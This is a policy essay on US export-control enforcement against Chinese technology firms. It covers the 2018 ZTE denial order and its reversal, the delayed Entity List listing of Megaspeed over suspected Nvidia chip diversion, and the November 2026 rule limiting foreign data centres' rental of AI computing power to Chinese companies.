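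Richard Majauskas, the acting assistant secretary for export enforcement, refused. He wrote that further investigation could not make the statements true, and that ZTE had taken equally irrational risks before. He thought paying another $300 million was unlikely to make the company honest when paying $892 million had not. He called ZTE "incapable of being, or unwilling to be, a reliable and trustworthy recipient" of American goods. On 15 April he activated the full ban, which was to last until March 2025, and described the decision as "within my discretion".

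ZTE had little to gain from lying and an enormous amount to lose, yet the threat did not deter it. ZTE probably expected nobody to check, and for fourteen months after the first letter nobody asked for the underlying records. It may also be that nobody at ZTE weighed the risk to the whole company, and that managers were protecting colleagues who had carried out orders. A heavier penalty would have done little about either problem, but an earlier request for copies of the reprimands would have exposed the lie in the first letter before the government signed the settlement.

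Majauskas was right that another fine looked weak. But he compared the fine only with the longest ban available, though he could have imposed a shorter one. His order also set an end date but listed nothing ZTE could do to regain supply sooner.

### The ban and Trump's reversal

The order barred anyone from sending ZTE goods covered by American export rules, financing its purchases of them, or servicing the American equipment it already owned. The Entity List, by comparison, allows for licensed sales. *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE*, a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, pointed out that the ban covered even common off-the-shelf components and commercial software.

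The denial order took effect immediately, with no period for winding down contracts. Reuters' *China's ZTE may pay more than $1 billion to the US* (2025) says the loss of chips, software and components forced ZTE to halt major operations. American suppliers, including the chipmaker Qualcomm, lost a large customer. Compliance Week's *The ZTE Department of Commerce Monitor* describes Qualcomm's parts as critical to ZTE's phones and networking gear. Within days, Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018) reported a broad impact on ZTE's customers too, since telephone companies depended on ZTE for parts and repairs.

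On 13 May, while negotiating a trade deal with China, Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business "fast". He added, "Too many jobs in China lost" (reproduced in Radical Compliance's *FAQs on ZTE's Compliance Settlement*). He had already instructed the Commerce Department to arrange the company's return.

ZTE and the bureau signed new terms on 7 June, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*.

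| | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the US government | $892 million | A further $1 billion |
| Held back | $300 million, which ZTE would owe after a breach | $400 million in escrow at an American bank |
| Suspended denial order | Seven years | Ten years |
| Outside monitor | Appointed by a court for three years | Also a coordinator chosen by the bureau for ten years |
| Audits | Six | Nine |
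| Management | Four officials removed | Both boards of directors and all senior managers replaced |

ZTE paid the billion dollars in June and made the escrow deposit in July. Majauskas then ended the ban with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), which left the new suspended order in place.

Members of both parties objected, but the ban stayed lifted. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, added an amendment to the Senate's defence bill that would have stopped Trump from easing the penalties until he certified that ZTE had obeyed American law for a year. After the June agreement, Van Hollen joined the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer in proposing to restore the ban, according to Wiley Rein's *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). Another Democrat,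 Mark Warner, raised wider security concerns about the company.

Trump could reverse the ban so easily because his own administration had imposed it, under regulations that the executive controlled. Clinton had needed new legislation to ease most of the 1998 penalties on India and Pakistan. The senators were trying to impose a similar constraint on Trump after he had already promised Xi relief for ZTE.

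### Escrow and monitors

In April 2018 the bureau could only impose a fine it considered useless, a ban that might ruin the company, or a shorter ban. The June agreement gave it more options. The escrow money is already in an American bank, so the bureau can collect it without waiting for ZTE to pay, and it can take only part of the sum for a minor breach. If ZTE keeps to the terms until June 2028, it gets the money back. An official reluctant to ruin a company might well take $50 million from it, so this is the smaller, more believable kind of threat that Schelling recommended.

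The coordinator makes a breach easier to detect. He has access to ZTE's staff, records and buildings, and must promptly tell the bureau of credible evidence that the company has failed to report illegal transactions. ZTE pays for him and at least six assistants. It also agreed to let American officials check how customers in China use American goods, outside the usual arrangement between the two governments. In the Commerce Department's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross argued that the monitoring, escrow and suspended order together would protect national security.

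But monitoring has limits. ZTE had already agreed to a court-appointed monitor when it sent the false letter of July 2017. The coordinator's job covers export controls, so he need not look for other crimes. His independence also depends on who picks him. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) announced in August that Ross had chosen Roscoe Howard after a rigorous search. Ross had first rejected a "Never Trump" lawyer, according to the Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. Commerce's Ross picks ZTE monitor after rejecting 'Never Trump' lawyer*. If politics influenced the choice, both ZTE and Congress had some reason to be wary of Howard's findings.

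The agreement also shows why an automatic penalty fits badly with close supervision. Paying the coordinator's staff late or failing to cooperate fully with him may count as a breach. These broad terms give the bureau early warning of trouble, but only because it can respond to a late payment without banning ZTE for ten years.

### Whether the ban changed ZTE

The ban led to changes that fines had not. After paying $892 million, ZTE still had not disciplined the people responsible for the violations. Within eight weeks of losing access to American parts, it had agreed to replace its leadership, pay a larger penalty than the first and accept monitors chosen by the US government.

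The reprimands are weaker evidence, because ZTE had told the bureau that it sent them in March, before the ban. In June, Fortune (2018) cited a South China Morning Post report that ZTE was sending such letters to 35 current and former employees and trying to recover bonuses from those who had left. The ban may have sped this up, but the bureau's request for records had prompted it.

The larger concessions depended on the ban being negotiable. If nobody could have lifted it, ZTE might well have gone out of business, and would have had no reason to accept new managers or monitors. So the bargain itself was less of a problem than how Trump began it. He announced that he wanted ZTE back in business before his officials had agreed any terms, which can't have helped them negotiate. He cited Chinese jobs and his work with Xi, neither of which depended on ZTE behaving better.

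ZTE's later record is mixed. According to Roth's *ZTE's probation for selling US-made products to Iran and North Korea*, its court probation ended in March 2022, five years after the guilty plea instead of the three first agreed. In *首席出口管制合规官致业务合作伙伴的季度通讯稿* (2026), a quarterly letter to business partners, ZTE's chief export compliance officer described revised manuals and a new review of warning signs. The company also sells its compliance software to other Chinese companies, including a carmaker and a sportswear firm. That suggests a real investment in compliance, though ZTE's letters of 2016 and 2017 also stressed its commitment.

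In December 2025, Reuters reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether ZTE had bribed foreign officials in South America and elsewhere to win contracts. Two people familiar with the matter said a settlement could cost ZTE more than $1 billion, and one said it could cost $2 billion or more. ZTE's profit the year before was $1.16 billion. According to Caixin's *ZTE Faces Renewed U.S. Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025), ZTE confirmed that it was in talks with the department and said it opposed all corruption.

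One of Reuters' sources dated the latest suspected bribe to 2018. A bribe before the June settlement would be little evidence of whether the settlement worked, but a later one would mean ZTE was bribing officials while on probation. The Commerce Department is reviewing the same facts to see whether ZTE broke the 2018 agreement. A breach would let the department restore the ban. Bribery is not itself an export violation, so the department would probably have to find a related export offence, a false statement or a breach of the criminal plea deal, which the agreement also requires ZTE to honour.

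No settlement of the bribery case had been published by the following summer. McBride, in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, notes that the Justice Department's list of corporate bribery cases, last updated in July 2026, had only one entry for that year, against another company. *FCC Wants To Fine Covered Chinese Cos. $188K* (Dreid, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US telecoms regulator proposed fining ZTE and another Chinese firm, Hytera, more than $180,000 for not disclosing all their corporate identities. The sum is trivial, but ZTE is again accused of failing to give American officials complete information. Neither case involves a new illegal shipment to Iran. The ban and the monitoring may have improved ZTE's handling of exports without making the company more honest in general.

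### What other companies could learn

Three days after the ban, Winston & Strawn's *The Department of Commerce Announces the Activation of ZTE's Export Denial Order* (2018) told clients that failing to keep the terms of a settlement could be costly. By July, however, a large company could conclude that the United States would not let a total cut-off run its course. Such a company would then expect to lose about what ZTE lost in getting the ban lifted, rather than its whole business. ZTE still paid $1 billion, put another $400 million at risk, lost three months of business and had to replace every senior manager. Replacing the managers may deter other companies more than the money does, because senior managers decide whether to cheat.

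Relief was not guaranteed either. In 2019 the United States put Huawei, ZTE's larger Chinese rival, on a trade blacklist that restricted its access to American technology. In November 2026 a New York jury convicted Huawei of bank fraud, sanctions violations and stealing trade secrets, among other charges. The Business Times' *Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (2026) cites experts who think the criminal case did not undermine Huawei's business, because the company had diversified and become important to China's AI plans. Other Chinese companies could conclude from the two cases that a deal with the United States is possible, but that it is safer not to depend on American technology.

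Investors still took the threat to ZTE seriously in 2025. Its Hong Kong shares fell 13% after the bribery report, according to The Bamboo Works' *ZTE is a telecoms company*. If investors believed that a new ban would wipe out the company's value, and ignored the likely fine, the report raised their estimate of the chance of a ban by only about 13 percentage points. If they thought a ban would halve the company's value, the figure would be 26 points. Some of the fall must reflect the fine, so the true figures are probably lower.

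### Replacing American parts

The ban gave ZTE a reason to stop depending on American suppliers. ZTE's *中興通訊發布2025年度可持續發展報告* (2026) reports that the company spent 22.76 billion yuan on research in 2025, about 17% of its revenue, with chips among its priorities. ZTE also uses low-power chips of its own design. By June 2026 it had filed about 6,100 chip patent applications, according to 杨's *中兴通讯：上半年营收780亿，再创新高，算力营收占比超35%* (2026). It is hard to say how much of this follows from the 2018 ban, because the later restrictions on Huawei and China's own industrial policy gave it the same reason. Patents also measure design work, and a company that can design a chip may still be unable to get it made.

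ZTE still depends on American parts. In late 2025 it was buying Qualcomm chips for its high-end phones and parts from Intel, AMD and other American firms for its phones, servers and network equipment. Servers are among its fastest-growing products, and sales of servers and storage rose by nearly 60% in the first half of 2026. If many of those servers use Intel or AMD processors, ZTE's server business may be relying more on American parts even as the company designs more of its own chips. A short ban followed by restored supply gives a buyer a warning and time to act on it, but more than seven years later a second ban could still do ZTE serious damage.

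## Megaspeed: a slow response to suspected diversion of AI chips

ZTE lost its American supply within six weeks of admitting that it had lied to the US government. The government acted much more slowly against Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based firm that rents out computing power from Nvidia's AI chips and has admitted nothing. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was diverting restricted chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. About seventeen months later, on 23 November 2026, the department added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods.

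### From the first inquiry to the listing

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in March 2023. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, the company's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, more than any other buyer in South-East Asia. Megaspeed rented much of that computing power to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. The US government had allowed such rentals for years, the Hindustan Times notes, even to Chinese firms that could not buy the chips. But investigators suspect that some of the chips themselves went to China.

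Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its inquiry after spotting suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list of customers it refuses to supply. The same month, American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation.

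The US Commerce Department added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. In June 2026, Reuters had reported that the administration was holding back more than 100 other listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

In November 2026, members of Congress demanded to know why Megaspeed was still off the list. Commerce listed it on 23 November. The filing gave only a general reason and no new evidence, so political pressure explains the timing better than anything investigators had found.

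### Suspicion and proof

Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance. By late November 2026, neither department had announced charges against it. Their joint statement promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and cited 17 people charged with smuggling chips in six separate investigations. As RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) points out, the statement identified none of them as a Megaspeed defendant.

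Singapore opened its own investigation into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers in February 2025. The authorities concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed such an offence, partly because they had received limited information from the United States and elsewhere. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning, because the police thought she had played down her role in Megaspeed. The police are still investigating the company and six other people. According to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the chips had gone to other countries without entering Singapore, which makes them harder to trace.

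The public case against Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, is weaker. Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity, and took some of their assets as security. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that data-centre firms and their customers often make such arrangements. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Paying a supplier in advance is not diversion, though Commerce may have evidence it has not published.

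On 19 November a shareholder sued Alibaba and its chief executive in New York, alleging that the company had understated its export-control risks and left out important facts about Megaspeed. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal* notes that the court has not yet certified the case as a class action. The suit concerns what Alibaba told investors, so the shareholder could win without proving that anyone diverted chips.

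### How the Entity List works

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and from the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the Entity List. *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, a regulation of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a firm has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee does not have to prove a violation. A firm can pose a significant risk through no fault of its own, for example if its government keeps preventing American inspections.

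Once a firm is on the list, anyone who wants to send it the goods named in its entry must apply for a licence. BIS reviews applications for Megaspeed and the other six under a presumption of denial, which means it will refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing was worded broadly enough to cover chips made outside the United States. A BIS spokesman told Eastland and Diaz (*US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*) that it was now unlawful to export any advanced AI chips to Megaspeed, wherever they were made.

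The listing took effect immediately, but shipments already on their way got thirty days' grace, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. BIS can act more quickly by telling an individual supplier, orally at first, that sales to a particular customer need a licence. Under eCFR's *Part 744*, this notice requires the same evidence as a listing, but goods in transit must stop until BIS licenses them. BIS could therefore have made Nvidia's halt legally binding in June 2025 without publishing anything. The departments' timeline includes no such notice.

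A listed firm can write to the committee's chair to ask for removal. It must show that it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or that it no longer poses a significant risk. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires only a majority vote to add a firm but a unanimous vote to remove one, and allows the firm no further administrative appeal. Suppose each of five agencies has an independent 80% chance of agreeing to remove a firm. At least three would agree 94% of the time, but all five would agree only 33% of the time. An agency that loses the vote can take the matter to more senior officials and finally to the president, so the real odds of removal may be better, but it is still much easier to list a firm by mistake than to correct the mistake.

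### How much evidence a cut-off needs

Let p be the chance that a buyer is diverting chips, H the harm that a cut-off prevents if it is, and C the cost to the buyer if it is not. Cutting off supply is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

which means that p must be greater than C/(C + H). Suppose a three-month suspension would cost an honest buyer 1 and prevent harm of 4 by a dishonest one. It is then justified whenever p is above 20%. A listing with no end date might ruin an honest buyer, at a cost of 20, and prevent harm of 10. That requires p to be above 67%. These numbers are invented, and someone who expects diverted chips to give China a decisive military advantage would use a much larger H and accept weaker evidence.

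A 20% chance of diversion could reasonably count as a "significant risk", but under the Entity List that finding carries the same open-ended penalty as established misconduct. In an earlier rule in the Federal Register, BIS listed six firms that had repeatedly been evasive or given false or incomplete information during inspections, and they too got a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. A firm that merely looks risky faces the same loss of supply as one that has misled inspectors, although only the second may also face prosecution. This weakens deterrence a little, as any risk of a false alarm does.

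The listing may also wrongly place PT Megaspeed International, one of the seven firms, in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry says the firm is not Malaysian and does not operate or rent a data centre there.

### Nvidia's own cut-off

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of Commerce's request for its records. It could act quickly because a supplier can refuse a sale without a committee vote, published evidence or a stated reason. The departments' statement gives no reason for Nvidia's decision. Refusing sales this way is harsh on a customer that may be innocent, but the supplier can resume them once it is satisfied, without asking five agencies to agree.

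A private list binds only the company that keeps it. McGuire says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's halt, and asks whether the halt covered its subsidiaries. The $4.6 billion figure covers imports up to November 2025, five months after the halt, but doesn't show how much arrived in those months. An Entity List designation applies to every seller of the goods it covers, and other governments notice it. The day after the listing, Malaysia said it would advise data-centre operators not to provide space or services to the seven firms, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* in Tom's Hardware.

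Suppliers also earn money from the sales they are supposed to police. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner soon after Megaspeed was founded. By the time Nvidia stopped selling to it in 2025, federal investigators were asking for its records, so the halt is better evidence that suppliers respond to investigators than that they would cut off a large customer unprompted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked on CNBC whether Nvidia had known its client and made a serious effort to prevent leakage. Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee export compliance.

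### Who held up the listing

Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. On 13 November he said that other departments had pushed for a listing but "Commerce had the pen". According to RedState, a conservative news site, he said four agencies had wanted a listing for months. In a letter two days later, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk. After the listing, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said the department still had to explain to Congress "why this took so long". House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case.

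The two departments defended the investigation in their joint statement. They said Commerce had opened it through its own monitoring, and praised the work of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Attorney General Todd Blanche. They also cited the 17 smuggling defendants and an eighteen-fold rise in penalties compared with the Biden administration. These points answer the charge that nobody was enforcing the rules, but they don't explain why Megaspeed stayed off the list for so long.

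President Trump attributed the slow response to Lutnick being careful not to upset China. If so, Commerce considered trade diplomacy as well as the evidence, much as earlier presidents had weighed Pakistan's enrichment against the war in Afghanistan. The criminal investigation may also have contributed to the delay. RedState, citing the New York Times, says that the Justice Department asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. But the usual worry about alerting a suspect was a weak reason to wait after June 2025, by which time agents had visited the company and questioned its chief executive.

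The committee's rules make Bessent's complaint hard to interpret. Any member agency can propose a listing, and the committee must vote within thirty days unless all its members agree to wait. If the four agencies he mentioned were members, they had more than enough votes. However, the thirty days begin only when the chair, who comes from Commerce, circulates the proposal, and the rules set no deadline for circulating it. After the vote, BIS drafts the published listing, also without a deadline. Either nobody made a formal proposal or one stalled at one of these steps, and it is unclear from the public accounts which happened.

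### What an automatic rule would have done

An automatic rule could have cut off Megaspeed much earlier, but most of the events that could have triggered it are weak evidence of wrongdoing by the company.

| Date | Possible trigger | Effect of an automatic cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry | Supply ends on suspicion alone |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for sales records | Megaspeed loses supply because of a question to its supplier |
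| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling | One company's unexplained decision binds every other supplier |
| June 2025 | Agents visit Megaspeed | Supply ends only if the company obstructs the visit or cannot account for its chips |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department leads a criminal investigation | Supply ends before any charge |
| None by late November 2026 | Prosecutors charge Megaspeed | Supply continues |

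The site visit is the best of these triggers. Refusing inspectors access or giving them false information is the buyer's own act, and the regulations already treat it as grounds for listing. A rule could add failure to account for chips within a fixed time. The departments have not published what their agents found in June 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a rule would have caught Megaspeed. If the company had accounted for every chip, it would rightly have faced no penalty under the rule. Tying the penalty to Nvidia's halt would be worse, because a supplier might hesitate to refuse a customer if it knew that refusing would cut the customer off everywhere.

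Megaspeed's imports began in June 2024. If they were spread evenly until November 2025, they came to about $270 million a month, and a mistaken three-month suspension would have delayed roughly $800 million of hardware. The firm could have kept running the chips it already had, whereas a reactor without fuel shuts down. Mistakenly suspending chip sales therefore does less immediate harm than mistakenly cutting off fuel, so it is reasonable to suspend them on weaker evidence. But a late cut-off of chips also achieves less, because the buyer keeps those already delivered.

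A mistaken cutoff could still destroy the business if it lasted a long time. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024 and had pledged its entire business to Apex as security. Losing access to replacement parts or Malaysian data centres might cause it to default, even if investigators later cleared it.

Ricketts proposed a more limited automatic rule a few days before the listing. His bill would have given Commerce thirty days to decide whether to list Megaspeed, with restrictions in the meantime. If a similar general rule had started the thirty days at the site visit, Commerce would have had to decide by the end of July 2025, almost sixteen months before it did. It might still have decided against a listing, perhaps for diplomatic reasons, but it would have had to do so openly. Such a rule seems better suited to this case than an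 automatic listing, because the evidence was uncertain and the clearest failure was that nobody had to make a decision.

Such a deadline would be safer in a statute than in a regulation that Commerce can suspend. In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule that automatically extends Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms. It soon suspended the rule for a year, then in November 2026 extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* notes that the new date matches an extension of the trade truce between the United States and China.

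## New limits on AI chips already sold or rented out

Four days before it listed Megaspeed, BIS brought in a rule that also affects data centres and customers nobody has accused of a breach. Many foreign data centres now need a licence to keep renting large amounts of computing power from American chips to Chinese companies, even under existing contracts. Over the previous eighteen months, the US government had dropped one set of limits, made it easier to sell some chips to China, and then told exporters that an older restriction had applied all along.

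### A requirement that seemed to lapse

The older restriction, which dates from November 2023, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, Macau or 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, or to such a company's foreign subsidiaries. An exporter therefore needed a licence to send these chips to a Beijing firm's Malaysian subsidiary.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. The rule also moved the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips into its worldwide licensing scheme. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Exporters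 could not tell whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to keep applying for these licences.

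Reuters described the guidance as closing a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created. Many chips had probably been delivered by then. Nobody has published a count, but one industry source quoted by Reuters put the number exported in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, who later questioned the wording of the Megaspeed listing, thought Chinese companies had very likely bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips "at scale".

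The guidance let genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules go on using and servicing those chips "until further notice". It gave no such protection to exporters who had shipped without a licence, and BIS referred them to its procedure for disclosing violations voluntarily. It was fair to spare operators who might have relied on a public announcement, but the guidance gave them no end date to plan around.

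### The rule of November 2026

The guidance dealt with Chinese companies that bought chips abroad. Others rented chips that stayed in a country such as Malaysia and used them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give companies from the restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The bureau decides applications case by case.

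The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on how many calculations a chip can do per second and how precise they are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips to exceed the limit, but only 223 of the newer B300s, or four large racks of them. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice that amount each year without a licence. But that allowance covered every use of the chips, whereas the new limit counts only the computing power available to companies from the restricted countries.

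Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid. Data centres that share their workloads count as one, even if they are linked only digitally. A customer from outside China also counts if it is training a model for a Chinese company. Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them, and if the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. But AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a note from a Chinese law firm, finds it uncertain whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. Ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would be far below the limit on the first reading and above it on the second.

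The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement. It also does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

A separate licence requirement covers all advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties. A Brazilian bank that wants the chips for its own use now needs a licence, even if it has done nothing wrong and has no Chinese customers.

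The same document formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI model.

### How far the rule is retroactive

The rule is not retroactive for new shipments. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that goods already on their way on 19 November could still travel under the old rules if they arrived by 21 December.

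If a data centre abroad starts renting chips it has already installed to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale. The rule adds a condition to old equipment, but an operator can comply by keeping its present customers.

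Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have no such option and must get a licence within ninety days or "face future export restrictions". VOA reports that BIS issued further guidance on 1 December requiring some of these operators to get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. AnJie Broad warns that they must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

This tightens the limits retroactively, with ninety days' notice and no exemption for existing contracts. It is less severe than Canada's uranium embargo of 1977, which stopped deliveries to customers in good standing until they accepted new terms. But an operator could apply promptly and still have to stop services because BIS was slow to decide. BIS could let services continue while it considers applications filed on time. It would be wise to set a final date for this exemption, because a similar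 one at Tarapur risked lasting for years.

The penalty for missing the deadline is also unclear. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. An operator that buys no more chips and keeps the same customers is arguably not exporting or transferring anything. The threat of future restrictions would still matter to an operator that needs replacements or wants to expand. AnJie Broad thinks carrying on without a licence might count as an unauthorised change of use, which could lead to fines, loss of supply or being added to the Entity List.

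The document is most retroactive in its explanation of the 2023 restriction on chips exported "for an entity" in a restricted country. BIS now says this has always included chips for a data centre where such an entity was the only remote user or used more than half of the computing power. On this reading, some rental arrangements that companies thought were legal have involved violations since 2023. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

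BIS's past advice makes that reading hard to accept. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the export rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests BIS doubted it already had them. Congress has not passed the bill. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

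BIS can answer that the earlier opinions addressed whether a company renting out computing power was exporting anything, while the 2023 restriction covers the shipment of the chips. An exporter that knew a data centre was being built for one Chinese tenant had some reason to think the chips were "for" that tenant. The argument is much weaker if the Chinese company became the main customer only after the chips arrived. And no one could have worked out a 50% threshold from the phrase "for an entity".

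The old and new tests can also give different results. A data centre that rents 4,000 of its 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company is over the new limit but under the old test's 50% threshold. One that rents out 600 of its 1,000 chips is under the new limit, but on BIS's reading the original shipment may have been illegal.

This creates a problem for operators whose main customer is Chinese. To get a licence they would presumably have to describe their existing services, which BIS might treat as evidence that someone had broken the 2023 restriction, and the licence would cover only future services. Some operators may quietly end the contract instead, and others may say nothing and hope BIS does not notice. BIS would probably learn more if it promised not to punish past arrangements that operators disclosed by the deadline, unless they had hidden who the customer was.

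### What Chinese developers expect to lose

Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, trains its models on rented computing power and prefers foreign providers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot released its last three models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The same person thought the next, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027.

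That account of the worst case comes from one anonymous person. The rule requires licences rather than banning rentals, and BIS may grant some. Moonshot can also use foreign data centres below the limit, though these would help it run finished models more than train new ones. This is because a large training run needs many chips working together, and BIS counts linked data centres as one.

Looking for other suppliers, Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Renting there would avoid the special requirement for the five countries, but the limit on data centres applies worldwide. Moonshot also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

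Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model, which was due in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, but American companies' measures against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) had already held it up.

Companies that use Chinese chips lose less under the rule. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, and that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, but he thinks the switch to domestic chips could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to restrictions. If he is right, the rule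 reduces the leverage of a future cut-off.

The limits also hurt companies outside China. Dechert warns lenders that licensing problems could reduce a data centre's revenue and the value of its equipment as collateral. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Business Times, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list. The rule allows licensed shipments there, so even customers who might qualify for a licence could be without new servers for a time.

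### Licences to sell chips to China

The US government was approving chip sales to China while it restricted what Chinese companies could do abroad. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it granted licences for about 879,000 chips for Chinese buyers. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell some advanced chips to China.

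Suppliers have approval to ship the 879,000 chips, but that doesn't mean the chips have been delivered. A licence doesn't oblige anyone to buy, and each sale must still meet its conditions. Under the January policy, set out in the Federal Register, an independent laboratory must test the chips before they leave the United States, and the buyer must screen remote users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If that cap applied to all 879,000 chips, suppliers would have to ship about 1.76 million of the same products to American customers before the last one could go to China. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese companies have gained.

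The approvals and the November rule can be consistent, because both give BIS a chance to examine large transactions and attach conditions. The government can reasonably want to approve sales itself while closing a route that needed no approval. The two policies may look inconsistent because the approved sales are so large. If all the licensed chips were H200s, which count the same as H100s, they would provide about 1,160 times the computing power that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

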